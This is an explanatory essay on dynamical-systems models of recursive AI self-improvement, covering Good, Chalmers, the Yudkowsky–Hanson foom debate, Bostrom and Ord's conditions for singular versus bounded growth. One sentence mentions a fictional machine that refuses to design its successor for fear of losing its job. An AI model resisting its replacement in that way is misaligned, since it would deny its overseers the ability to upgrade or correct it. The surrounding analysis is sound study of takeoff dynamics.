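# Feedback, saturation and attractors in models of self-improving software and intelligence

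## How growth that feeds on itself is written as an equation

AI systems now do part of the work of building AI systems. If the resulting better systems do more of that work, the process is called recursive self-improvement, whether people still do nearly all of the work or none of it. To forecast where the process leads, researchers model it as a dynamical system, which is a quantity, or a set of quantities, together with a rule for how it changes from its present state. Physicists, engineers and economists use dynamical systems to study feedback of all kinds, and researchers also model populations and epidemics this way. Models of self-improving software use the same few equations, and much of the disagreement over whether AI progress will run away, level off or do something in between is about which terms belong in them.

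### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

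Good answered two objections. The first was that nobody would bother to build a machine of merely human intelligence, since human reproduction is an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one built at double the cost would probably be ultraintelligent, which is a claim about how steeply capability rises with effort. The second objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good wrote that the machine could instead improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment. He thought it more probable than not that all this would happen before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the argument does not depend on the date.

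Good was more cautious about the word "explosive" in an earlier version of the argument. In a note to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he explained that he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science, which is far short of infinite. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would run into insuperable problems of organisation, but he thought a ceiling unlikely.

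In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out a step that Good had left implicit. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design, and so more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, which gives a sequence of ever more intelligent machines. Chalmers points out that the argument assumes a measure that gives every system an intelligence value. People dispute that assumption, but we accept it for now and call the value A.

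Once "better" is a number, a gap in the argument shows. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 rises at every step. So does 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and it never gets past 2. That each machine improves on the last is true of both, so it cannot be what makes an explosion. What matters is how much better each machine is and how soon it arrives. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts the question in its general form:

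dA/dt = f(A)

The left side is the speed at which A is rising. The right side makes that speed depend on the current level of A, which is Good's loop in symbols. The function f determines how A grows.

### Fixed points, attractors and feedback

A marble in a bowl illustrates the vocabulary. Its state is its position and velocity, and gravity, friction and the slope of the bowl determine the rule. A marble released anywhere inside the bowl rolls back and forth, then comes to rest at the bottom.

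The bottom of the bowl is a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. Schöner's *Dynamical systems tutorial* defines a fixed point of an equation dx/dt = f(x) as a constant solution, so the fixed points are the values of x where f is zero. Here, a fixed point is called stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. A marble balanced on top of an overturned bowl is also at a fixed point, but an unstable one, because the slightest nudge sends it away for good.

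An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system tends toward from a whole region of starting points, called its basin of attraction. For a marble in a bowl, the bottom is an attractor. A lecture from Complexity Explorer, the Santa Fe Institute's teaching site, uses the marble to show that the basin has an edge, since a hard enough push sends it out of the bowl. The top of an upturned bowl is not an attractor, because only a perfectly placed or perfectly aimed marble ends up there. The mathematician John Milnor made this exact by requiring that the starting points drawn to an attractor have positive measure, so that a randomly chosen start has a nonzero chance of ending there. He also required that no smaller closed set draw essentially the same starting points. Attractors can be cycles or more complicated sets, but in models with a single quantity A they are usually points.

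The two bowls also show the two kinds of feedback. In the upright bowl, moving the marble to the left produces a push to the right. This is negative feedback, in which a change causes a change in the opposite direction, as when a thermostat cuts the heating in a warm room. On the upturned bowl, moving the marble to the left produces a push further left. This is positive feedback, in which a change causes further change in the same direction. Good's loop is positive feedback because more capability brings more improvement.

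Positive feedback need not explode, however. Suppose an improvement adds 1 unit to A, the improved software then finds a further improvement half as large, the next is half as large again, and so on. The total gain is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

Feedback can be positive in every round and still produce a limited total gain. If each round adds g times as much as the round before, with g between 0 and 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − g) times the first gain. That is twice the first gain for g = 0.5, ten times for g = 0.9 and a hundred times for g = 0.99. At g = 1, every round adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the last. A microphone near its own loudspeaker behaves in much the same way, making the room sound a little more resonant at low volume and howling once the volume passes a certain setting.

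### One equation and three regimes

To get a forecast out of dA/dt = f(A), somebody has to choose f. The common choice is a power of A:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here k scales the rate of improvement, and p, the growth exponent, determines how strongly A feeds back into that rate. (Ord writes r for this exponent, which growth economists also use for something else.) Doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^p, which is about 1.4 for p = 1/2, 2 for p = 1 and 4 for p = 2. The proportional growth rate, usually given as a percentage per year, is the rate of improvement divided by A, or kA^(p−1). As A rises, this falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1.

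**Below 1**, the solution from a starting value A₀ is

A = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

which for p = 1/2 and A₀ = 1 is simply (1 + kt/2)². Growth continues for ever, but as a power of time, and it eventually falls behind any exponential. With p = 0 it is a straight line. With p below zero each advance slows the next one, and A still never stops: Ord's list of cases goes as far as p = −999, for which A grows roughly as the thousandth root of time. He treats this endlessness as a by-product of the power law, whose diminishing returns can slow A but can never halt it. An exponent below 1 is therefore a different thing from the loop that faded out at 2, which had a ceiling.

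**At exactly 1**, the solution is A = A₀e^(kt), which is exponential growth, as in compound interest. Despite the positive feedback, the percentage growth rate stays constant, and so does the doubling time.

**When p is above 1**, the formula given for p below 1 still holds, but 1 − p is negative, so the quantity in square brackets shrinks over time. When that quantity reaches zero, A is infinite. Ord uses the term "singular growth" for growth that heads for infinity at a finite date.

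The table shows growth for four exponents. All four cases start at A₀ = 1 with k = 0.1 a year, so each initially grows at 10% a year.

| Year | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 2.78 | 5.00 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 3.92 | 100 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 | no value |
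| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 | no value |
| 50 | 12.3 | 148 | no value | no value |

After two years the four columns differ by a few per cent, less than the error in most measurements of AI progress. The p = 2 column has no entry after year 10, and the reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Start from dA/dt = kA² and gather everything that contains A on one side:

dA/A² = k dt

Adding up both sides from time 0 to time t gives

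1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, and so A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀), which is year 10 for the numbers in the table. The doubling times give the same date. Growing from 1 to 2 takes five years, from 2 to 4 takes two and a half, and from 4 to 8 takes one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. This is the same halving series that capped the total in the fading loop, applied here to waiting times instead of gains.

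For any p above 1, the blow-up date is 1/[(p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)]. With the table's numbers, that is year 20 for p = 1.5, year 100 for p = 1.1 and year 1,000 for p = 1.01. The mathematical boundary at p = 1 is sharp, but it is much less clear to an observer. At year 50, growth with p = 1.01 has reached 169, compared with 148 for the plain exponential.

An exponent of 2 can arise when researchers are programs running on the computers they improve. Chalmers calls the result a speed explosion, as distinct from an intelligence explosion, and traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. At speed S, the researchers do S years of work in each calendar year. Each year of work adds speed in proportion to S, so the speed gained per calendar year is proportional to S². If speed rises in jumps, the first doubling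 takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics forbid the series from continuing indefinitely, but he argues that it might continue until it reached physical limits, and that those limits probably lie far above human brains.

Most users of these models treat the infinity the same way. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity would reach it. Proponents believe that a hyperbola (the curve for p above 1) could fit a substantial part of the climb better than an exponential would, and could explain why the climb was so fast. On this reading, something that the equation leaves out must take over by the blow-up date.

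### Adding a ceiling

The missing something might be a damping term, a negative effect too small to notice at first that grows faster than the growth it opposes. Take the exponential case and subtract a term in A², scaled down by a large number K:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K = kA(1 − A/K)

This is the logistic equation. While A is a tiny fraction of K the bracket is close to 1 and growth is as good as exponential. As A approaches K the bracket approaches zero and growth slows to a halt, which is what saturation means. The result is an S-shaped curve:

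A = K/[1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−kt)]

The right side of the equation is zero at A = 0 and A = K, so those are the fixed points. K is stable because A rises when it is just below K and falls when it is just above, and a small gap between A and K shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt). Zero is unstable because any A slightly above it grows. Every positive starting value therefore leads to K, so the ceiling is an attractor whose basin is all positive A. In this model, a higher starting level or a larger k changes how soon A gets close to K but doesn't change the ceiling itself.

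The ceiling's effect is not visible early on. With A₀ still at 1, k at 0.1 and a ceiling of K = 1,000, the logistic curve reaches 7.34 at year 20, and the pure exponential reaches 7.39. At year 50 they are at 129 and 148. The logistic curve passes its halfway mark around year 69, and by year 100 it has nearly flattened out at 957, while the exponential has passed 22,000. While A is small, the logistic curve's percentage shortfall from the exponential is roughly equal to A as a percentage of the ceiling. Someone whose measurements are accurate to 10% will therefore not notice the shortfall until A is about a tenth of the ceiling, even if the equation is exactly right and the measurements are otherwise perfect. A long record of steady exponential growth rules out a ceiling just above the present level, but it does not show whether there is a higher one.

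Damping can also keep faster growth finite. The equation dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K) follows the p = 2 hyperbola closely at first and then levels off at K, so growth can look very like an explosion before it reaches a plateau. Ord observes that if K is many orders of magnitude above the starting value, a hyperbola that fits for only a short time might still fit over an enormous range of capability. He suggests that the damping could come from running out of room for improvement, or from the strain of a system's own growing size and complexity. The second would stop growth short of any optimum, and is close to the worry about oversized brains that Good set aside in 1962.

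Forecasters have drawn three expectations from these equations. Some expect a runaway, with feedback strong enough to keep A near a hyperbola for much of its rise. Others expect damping to dominate early and A to level off. The third forecast lies between these, and Ord finds it likelier than a true runaway. In the idealised model, A then outgrows every exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date.

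## The case that self-improvement either dies out or runs away

In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an influential argument that self-improvement would either stall or run away, with anything in between unlikely. He made it in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, which fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They used "foom" to mean an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly, which for Yudkowsky meant within weeks or hours. Hanson expected something gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account by someone who followed the debate as it happened.

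### Feeding the output back in

Yudkowsky started from the layers of work behind any solved problem. An engineer designs a bridge using knowledge of gravity. Scientists got that knowledge with the methods of science, people devised those methods with their brains, and natural selection shaped the brains. Almost all the influence runs one way, since a better bridge doesn't improve the engineer's brain. But an AI could be given the task of writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If its own memory uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one, and so change its own problem-solving system by solving an ordinary programming problem.

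He wrote this change as a substitution. A process with a constant source of effort behind it has an output y = F(t), which depends only on how much time has passed. Feeding the output back in turns this into

dy/dt = F(y)

so the speed of the process now depends on how much it has already produced. This is Ord's general equation, with a recipe for finding the function: take the curve that progress has followed so far and put y where t used to be.

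Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) illustrates the substitution with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. He is persuaded to buy a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, but he spends the interest too. The bond raises his total earnings after t years from $100,000t to $100,500t, so they still grow linearly. If he had held $100,000 of bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holding would have grown as $100,000e^(0.04t), doubling about every 17 years. This growth is exponential because he keeps reinvesting an amount proportional to his total holding.

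Yudkowsky's test for a strong loop is to change the output and see whether the rate changes too. Someone who buys $100 of bonds every year whatever happens will still buy $100 a year after finding $10,000 in the street, while someone who invests half of any money that turns up will earn more from then on. He tried the test on Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips. He guessed that the 18-month doubling time would move by about a month if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998 or received sealed ones from 2018. A reader objected that nobody could design or simulate modern chips on 1998 machines, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would buy more of them. Neither had figures from Intel, so the example illustrates the test but doesn't settle how strong that loop was.

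### The compiler and EURISKO

An optimising compiler translates a program into machine code and makes it run faster without changing what it computes. Programmers can write such a compiler in the language it compiles and run it on itself. The result is a faster compiler that makes the same optimisations as before, so a second pass produces an identical copy and no further speedup.

Yudkowsky also considered a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has finished looking for speed-ups, so a faster version would get further through the search. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, and the gains are proportional to the amount of searching, later passes bring it to 24% and then 24.8% above its original speed. This is another fading series, in which each pass adds a fifth as much as the last and the total gain never exceeds 25%.

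EURISKO could change much more of itself. Douglas Lenat built it in the 1980s around heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding good designs. Some of its heuristics proposed new ones, and heuristics could also revise one another. For example, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. EURISKO worked on circuit design and became champion of the war game Traveller without ever having played a human. By Lenat's account, most of the conceptual effort went into finding a notation in which the rules could usually modify themselves without breaking. Even so, EURISKO's improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stopped making progress even though Lenat was helping to prune the rules.

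Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets a person skip most of a search. Its changes were either blind or produced by simple rules. Readers pointed out that Lenat had his own theory, which he gave as his reason for moving on to Cyc, a project to build up an AI's knowledge piece by piece. One reader had the impression that EURISKO never stopped and that Lenat got bored of supervising it.

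Two stalled programs are weak evidence for a general law, especially since both began far below human ability. In 2008 nobody had an example of software that had crossed the threshold. Of Yudkowsky's three examples, only the reinvested bond keeps growing, and its growth of 4% a year neither dies out nor runs away.

### Why the middle looked narrow

Yudkowsky gave historical reasons for expecting AI to behave differently from a bond. He argued that natural selection, working without foresight and under roughly constant pressure, had improved brains at a steady or slightly quickening pace. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, although people can do far more than chimpanzees. He concluded that the search for better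 brain designs had met no diminishing returns up to the human level. Human brains had then produced technology at an exponential or slightly faster rate while hardly changing themselves.

Yudkowsky thought that if these stages were joined into a loop, so that the final output set the speed of the first stage, the result "should either flatline or blow up". Gradual growth would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", and he compared meeting that condition to flying through a keyhole. The summary in a rerun of *Recursive Self-Improvement*, his main post on the subject, describes the likelihood of anything resembling human-scale progress as "unbelievably low".

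He gave no calculation for this, and doubted that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such equations. But a toy version of the chain shows where the intuition may come from. Suppose the loop has five layers, and each layer's effectiveness is the previous layer's raised to some power. The growth exponent p for the whole loop is then the product of the five powers, so small departures from proportionality in each layer compound into a large one for the loop. If each power is 0.9, p is 0.59. If each is 1.1, p is 1.61, well into the range where growth reaches infinity at a finite date.

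### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky takes his picture of the threshold from the first nuclear reactor, which he describes in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium in layers at the University of Chicago, and Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

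The Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* reports that 57 layers were in place and 43 scientists were present on 2 December 1942, when the team began to withdraw the last control rod in stages. After each withdrawal, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. In the afternoon, Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that the count would now keep climbing. With the neutron multiplication factor, k, at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that he let the pile run.

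A thousand neutrons become 1,000k after one generation, 1,000k² after two, and so on. At k = 1.0006 the number doubles in about 1,155 generations, so a doubling time of two minutes means that a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. The table uses that generation time to compare Fermi's pile with one as far below the threshold as his was above it.

| Generations | Time | Neutrons at k = 0.9994 | Neutrons at k = 1.0006 |
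|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 942 | 1,062 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 minutes | 549 | 1,822 |
| 5,000 | 9 minutes | 50 | 20,100 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2 | 403,000 |
| 16,000 | 28 minutes | fewer than 1 | 14.7 million |

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* reports that later writers often describe recursive self-improvement as a chain reaction of this kind. Yudkowsky was more careful with the comparison, arguing that a self-improving AI would have no constant k because a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly. At best, a coarse view of the process might show an average k.

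Passing the threshold also doesn't determine how fast a loop improves. If a generation lasted a month instead of a tenth of a second, k = 1.0006 would double the rate of improvement every 96 years. A loop just below the threshold can still produce many improvements. Fermi's count levelled off above zero because stray neutrons from the uranium kept starting new chains, and at k = 0.9994 each chain totals 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700 neutrons, before it dies out. If human researchers kept feeding ideas into a loop with the same k, each idea would lead to about 1,700 improvements, though the loop would stop whenever the researchers did.

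One reader thought the story counted against Yudkowsky, because Fermi had used a powerful theory to predict the critical layer. In the debate, the reader argued, Hanson was predicting from an established body of theory, while Yudkowsky was warning him that surprises happen. Another reader replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, but agreed that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a model that would quantify his predictions.

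### Models that do run away

The models that come with numbers mostly get their runaway from speed, as in Solomonoff's four-year series of halving doubling times. *Sustained Strong Recursion* puts the same idea, researchers running on the chips they design, in continuous form. Let s be the speed of the computers and y the amount of working time the researchers have experienced. With human researchers, Moore's law is s = e^t in suitable units. If chips improve because of the work and not because of the calendar, the law should really be s = e^y. Researchers running at speed s pile up experience at rate s, so

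dy/dt = e^y

Dividing by e^y and integrating both sides gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C depends on the starting point. So y = −ln(C − t), and at time C the researchers have done an infinite amount of work.

Yudkowsky said that none of this would happen, and he didn't find the scenario very interesting because it has faster minds but no smarter ones. It does pass his test for a strong loop, since these researchers would progress 64 times as fast if they were given chips six doublings ahead of their own. It also shows how a long stall can look short from outside. If chip design got stuck for ten years of the researchers' time while they ran 64 times faster than people, everyone else would wait eight weeks.

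The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the runaway doesn't need exponential progress. As Ord tells it, Moravec noticed first that a quadratic speed-up from one generation of machines to the next would be enough and that a linear one would not. To see why, suppose every generation takes the same amount of design work, so that the wait for it shrinks as the machines get faster, and let the first take two years. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the total wait is

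2(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 3.3 years

If the nth generation is only n times as fast as the first, the total wait in years is 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), which has no limit. A thousand generations take 15 years and a million take 29. Moravec eventually placed the dividing line between a finite and an infinite wait just above this linear case, at speeds that grow as n log(n) log(log(n)) and so on.

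In the linear case, self-improvement neither runs away nor dies out. Each generation arrives sooner than the last, so machine speed grows exponentially in calendar time, doubling about every 1.4 years. Even if the nth generation were only √n times as fast as the first, speed would still rise at a constant rate forever. Solomonoff's and Moravec's runaways both require the time per generation to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely.

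### Bostrom's ratio and Chalmers's premise

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the loop a more general form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He made the rate at which a system's intelligence I increases a ratio:

dI/dt = O/R

Here O is optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve. People and the system both supply some of the effort, and Bostrom calls the point where the system starts to supply most of it the crossover.

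If O is roughly proportional to I from then on, the outcome depends on R. If R is constant, I grows exponentially. If R doubles whenever I doubles, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort and I grows linearly. If R falls as some power of I, however small the power, I becomes infinite in finite time. Such a runaway therefore requires the system to become easier to improve as it gets better, or its effort to grow faster than its intelligence, as it would if smarter researchers also worked faster.

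Chalmers's version of Good's argument depends on the premise that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine that is 10% better than its designer can build a successor 10% better than itself, and so on. After 25 generations the machines are almost 11 times as capable as the first, and after 50 they are 117 times as capable. If each percentage gain is instead half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5%, and so on), capability levels off 21% above where it began.

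Chalmers thought that gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. He suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person would design nothing important. But Chalmers's explosion requires only exponential growth, which exactly proportional gains produce if every generation takes the same time. It can therefore happen within the gap between dying out and running away that Yudkowsky considered narrow.

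### Negative feedback and Hanson's open question

Phil Goetz, a reader of the debate, called "flatline or blow up" its most important and controversial claim. He understood the intuition, but found it convincing only if the whole process contained no negative feedback, which he thought unlikely. Yudkowsky asked him for an example of negative feedback other than diminishing returns, which Yudkowsky thought history had nearly ruled out. Yudkowsky's own example was that governments and bureaucracies expand in good times and get in the way of growth. He didn't expect an AI to have this kind of negative feedback, because it comes from human stupidity and conflicting incentives, and he asked why an AI wouldn't simply remove any that it had.

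Goetz answered that stupidity is relative. He argued that societies grow as complex as they can manage, and he expected AIs to do the same, so actions would keep having unintended consequences at every level of ability. He didn't object to people calling foom probable, but he wanted to see equations with specific numbers before he would believe it was almost inevitable.

Nor did Goetz accept that history had disposed of diminishing returns. Knowledge feeds on itself, he argued, only while people keep taking it into new fields. Within one field, such as making faster chips, returns are logarithmic, and an AI that studies how to improve itself stays in one field. Take him at his word and let capability A be the logarithm of the total effort E spent so far, with new effort arriving at rate A:

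dE/dt = ln E

After a thousand units of time A is about 9, and after a million it is about 16.6. It never stops rising, but it would look flat. If the rate of effort rose exponentially with A, however, the same logarithmic returns would make A rise at a constant rate. Goetz's law therefore can't predict anything without a second law for how much effort a given capability can supply.

Hanson's objection was about the word "recursion". His favourite test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools to help them build better tools and in 1968 gave the first public demonstration of the mouse. Hanson says in Hanson and Yudkowsky that the team never became radically productive even at improving its own tools, and that it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement "usually run out quickly". Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's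 loop had not been recursive enough.

Hanson asked what "recursive" meant. If it meant accelerating growth, he wrote, it was an open question which scenarios were recursive. If it meant a loop in which each factor encourages the next, it was an open question whether the loop accelerates, and he knew of loops that did not. Yudkowsky said he meant neither, only replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y). Hanson answered that it was then an open question which AIs would make that replacement, and that "not recursive enough" made no sense if a system either makes it or doesn't. Yudkowsky compared Engelbart's inventions to bonds whose interest was too low to buy many more bonds, and agreed that most AIs would not take off. By then they were arguing about the size of the returns, which the change of equation does not determine.

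### How wide the gap is

Yudkowsky's substitution allows many outcomes between a stall and a blow-up. The table applies it to five functions, each starting from y = 1.

| Before feedback, y = F(t) | After feedback | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dy/dt = 1 | 1 + t |
| √t | dy/dt = √y | (1 + t/2)² |
| t | dy/dt = y | e^t |
| t² | dy/dt = y² | 1/(1 − t), infinite at t = 1 |
| e^t | dy/dt = e^y | −ln(1/e − t), infinite at t ≈ 0.37 |

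Two of the five reach infinity and none levels off. The compiler stops improving because it uses up a limited stock of improvements, and these functions don't include that limit. In the second row, a process with sublinear returns is faster after the substitution than before it, although Yudkowsky suggested in the comments that it would be slower. Even the chain of five layers at 0.9 each, whose exponent is 0.59, makes capability grow roughly as t^2.4.

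The gap is narrow only if the exponents inside it are improbable, and the mathematics doesn't determine how probable they are. Suppose every p between 0 and 2 is equally likely. The chance that p is exactly 1 is then zero, so exponential growth would need a coincidence. But half the probability lies below 1, where growth continues without a blow-up. Some exponents above 1 would also look ordinary for a long time. If capability starts out growing at 10% a year, any p between 1 and 1.2 puts the blow-up more than 50 years away. If it starts out growing at 100% a year, p has to be below 1.02 for the same delay.

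Yudkowsky later explained the keyhole in terms of speed. He argued that the human timescale of progress people are used to is a small part of the possible range, much as livable temperatures are rare in a universe that is mostly far colder or hotter than the Earth. The size of that part again depends on the probabilities assumed. If possible doubling times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to a million years, 19% of the probability falls between a month and 30 years, compared with 37% if the scale runs from an hour to a thousand years. A commenter added that an AI would start on the human timescale in any case, because people would do the early work of improving it and would keep making its parts.

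A process can also sit exactly on the boundary for a good reason. A second thousand dollars of bonds earns as much as the first because it buys more of the same thing, so the exponent is 1. Ord makes a related point about economists who call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case. It looks like one if the equation is a power law with an exponent picked at random, but that conclusion comes mostly from choosing a power law.

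Yudkowsky later revised part of the historical evidence. In 2008 he had argued from the premise that brains improved steadily under constant selection pressure. *New report*, the outline of his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, says that the pressure was probably increasing during human evolution. Steady improvement under rising pressure would be consistent with diminishing returns. The outline also says that the difficulty of improving intelligence almost certainly follows different curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers. It lists the minimal conditions for starting a foom as a "great open uncertainty".

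## The case for explosive growth that never becomes infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A grows exponentially at p = 1 and reaches infinity in finite time at every p above 1. Ord argues that the lack of anything in between is peculiar to the power law. Other equations give super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential, without ever reaching infinity. Such growth looks like a curiosity in models that treat improvement as continuous, but Ord argues that it becomes the default once a model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

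### How long the climb to infinity takes

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes a fiftieth of an hour to cover one kilometre. In the same way, if A is rising at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives the date of the blow-up:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Ord's blow-up condition is that this integral is finite, in which case its value is the time at which A becomes infinite. If the integral diverges, A stays finite at every date, however steeply it climbs. Ord adds that f(A) must be above zero at every level from A₀ upwards, because otherwise A would stop growing.

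For f(A) = A² the integral is 1/A₀, which agrees with the date that the algebra gave earlier. For f(A) = A it is infinite, since every doubling takes the same time and there are infinitely many doublings to get through. Ord's main example lies between these two:

dA/dt = A log A

The proportional growth rate is now log A (the natural logarithm), which rises without limit, so A outgrows every exponential. Starting from A = 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 units of time, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. The nth takes log((n + 1)/n). These times shrink towards zero, but the first N doublings together take log(N + 1), which has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. A thousand doublings take 6.9 units of time and a million take 13.8.

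To solve the equation, write u for log A. The growth rate of A is then du/dt, so the equation becomes du/dt = u, and u grows as an ordinary exponential. Converting back gives

A = A₀^(e^t)

This is doubly exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. After ten units it has 6,631 digits, but it is still finite, as it is at every later time.

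A small change to f(A) can determine whether A reaches infinity in finite time. Replacing log A with (log A)^1.1 makes A reach infinity after about 10.4 units of time from the same starting value. But multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives triple exponential growth with no blow-up, and a further factor of log(log(log A)) gives quadruple exponential growth. Ord uses the term "singular growth" instead of "hyperbolic growth" because curves that blow up need not be hyperbolas. If f(A) is A(log A)², A grows faster than every hyperbola, and if f(A) is e^A, it lags behind all of them until the last moment.

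### Kurzweil's preference

The futurist Ray Kurzweil had already argued for A log A in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge. The three discussed exponents between 1 and 2. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) wrote that he was surprised that just setting the exponent to 2 produced a singularity.

Kurzweil did not believe that growth would become infinite. In an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that infinite knowledge was hard to imagine given apparently finite matter and energy. He also thought that the trends to date matched a double exponential. He explained the extra factor of log A as a network effect. Ord, who worked out his own version before finding Kurzweil's, gives a similar explanation. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because they learn a little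 from one another. Going from a thousand researchers to a million then doubles what each contributes, so total progress becomes 2,000 times as fast instead of 1,000.

Ord accepts that this is a fragile way to get super-exponential growth. If ideas become even slightly harder to find as A rises, or if researchers duplicate some of one another's work, the logarithm may not make up for it. For example, replacing A log A with A^0.9 log A makes growth sub-exponential in the long run, although the proportional growth rate rises until A is about 22,000 and only then falls. The blow-up condition concerns behavior as A goes to infinity, and a process can behave differently from that for its whole useful life.

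### Improvement in rounds

Ord's stronger argument starts from the fact that AI systems improve in rounds rather than continuously. A person or an AI has to design a better chip or training method, deploy it, and then work with the resulting system. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds in rounds. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl grows in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter for most purposes, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

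To describe rounds, Ord replaces the differential equation with a difference equation:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Here A_n is capability after n rounds, and f(A_n) is what the next round adds. Take f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1. The continuous version becomes infinite at time 1. In discrete rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and after six rounds it is above 10 trillion. This growth is roughly doubly exponential, but A never becomes infinite, because each round adds a finite amount to a finite number. A also stays finite for any other f that gives a finite output for a finite input. Even with f(A) = e^A, which adds another level of exponentiation each round, A is finite after any finite number of rounds.

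So a singularity requires infinitely many rounds, and whether they fit into a finite time depends on how long each one takes. Ord calls this length the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He writes T_n for the length of the nth round and attaches these lengths to the difference equation, which turns it into what he calls a time-embedded difference equation. His theorem then gives two conditions for a singularity, both of which must hold:

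- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave A finite. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed level however many rounds there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and A passes every level before then.

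Ord uses two examples to show that neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. The gains are vastly larger in the first example, but A never becomes infinite because the generation times shrink slightly too slowly. The second example reaches a singularity.

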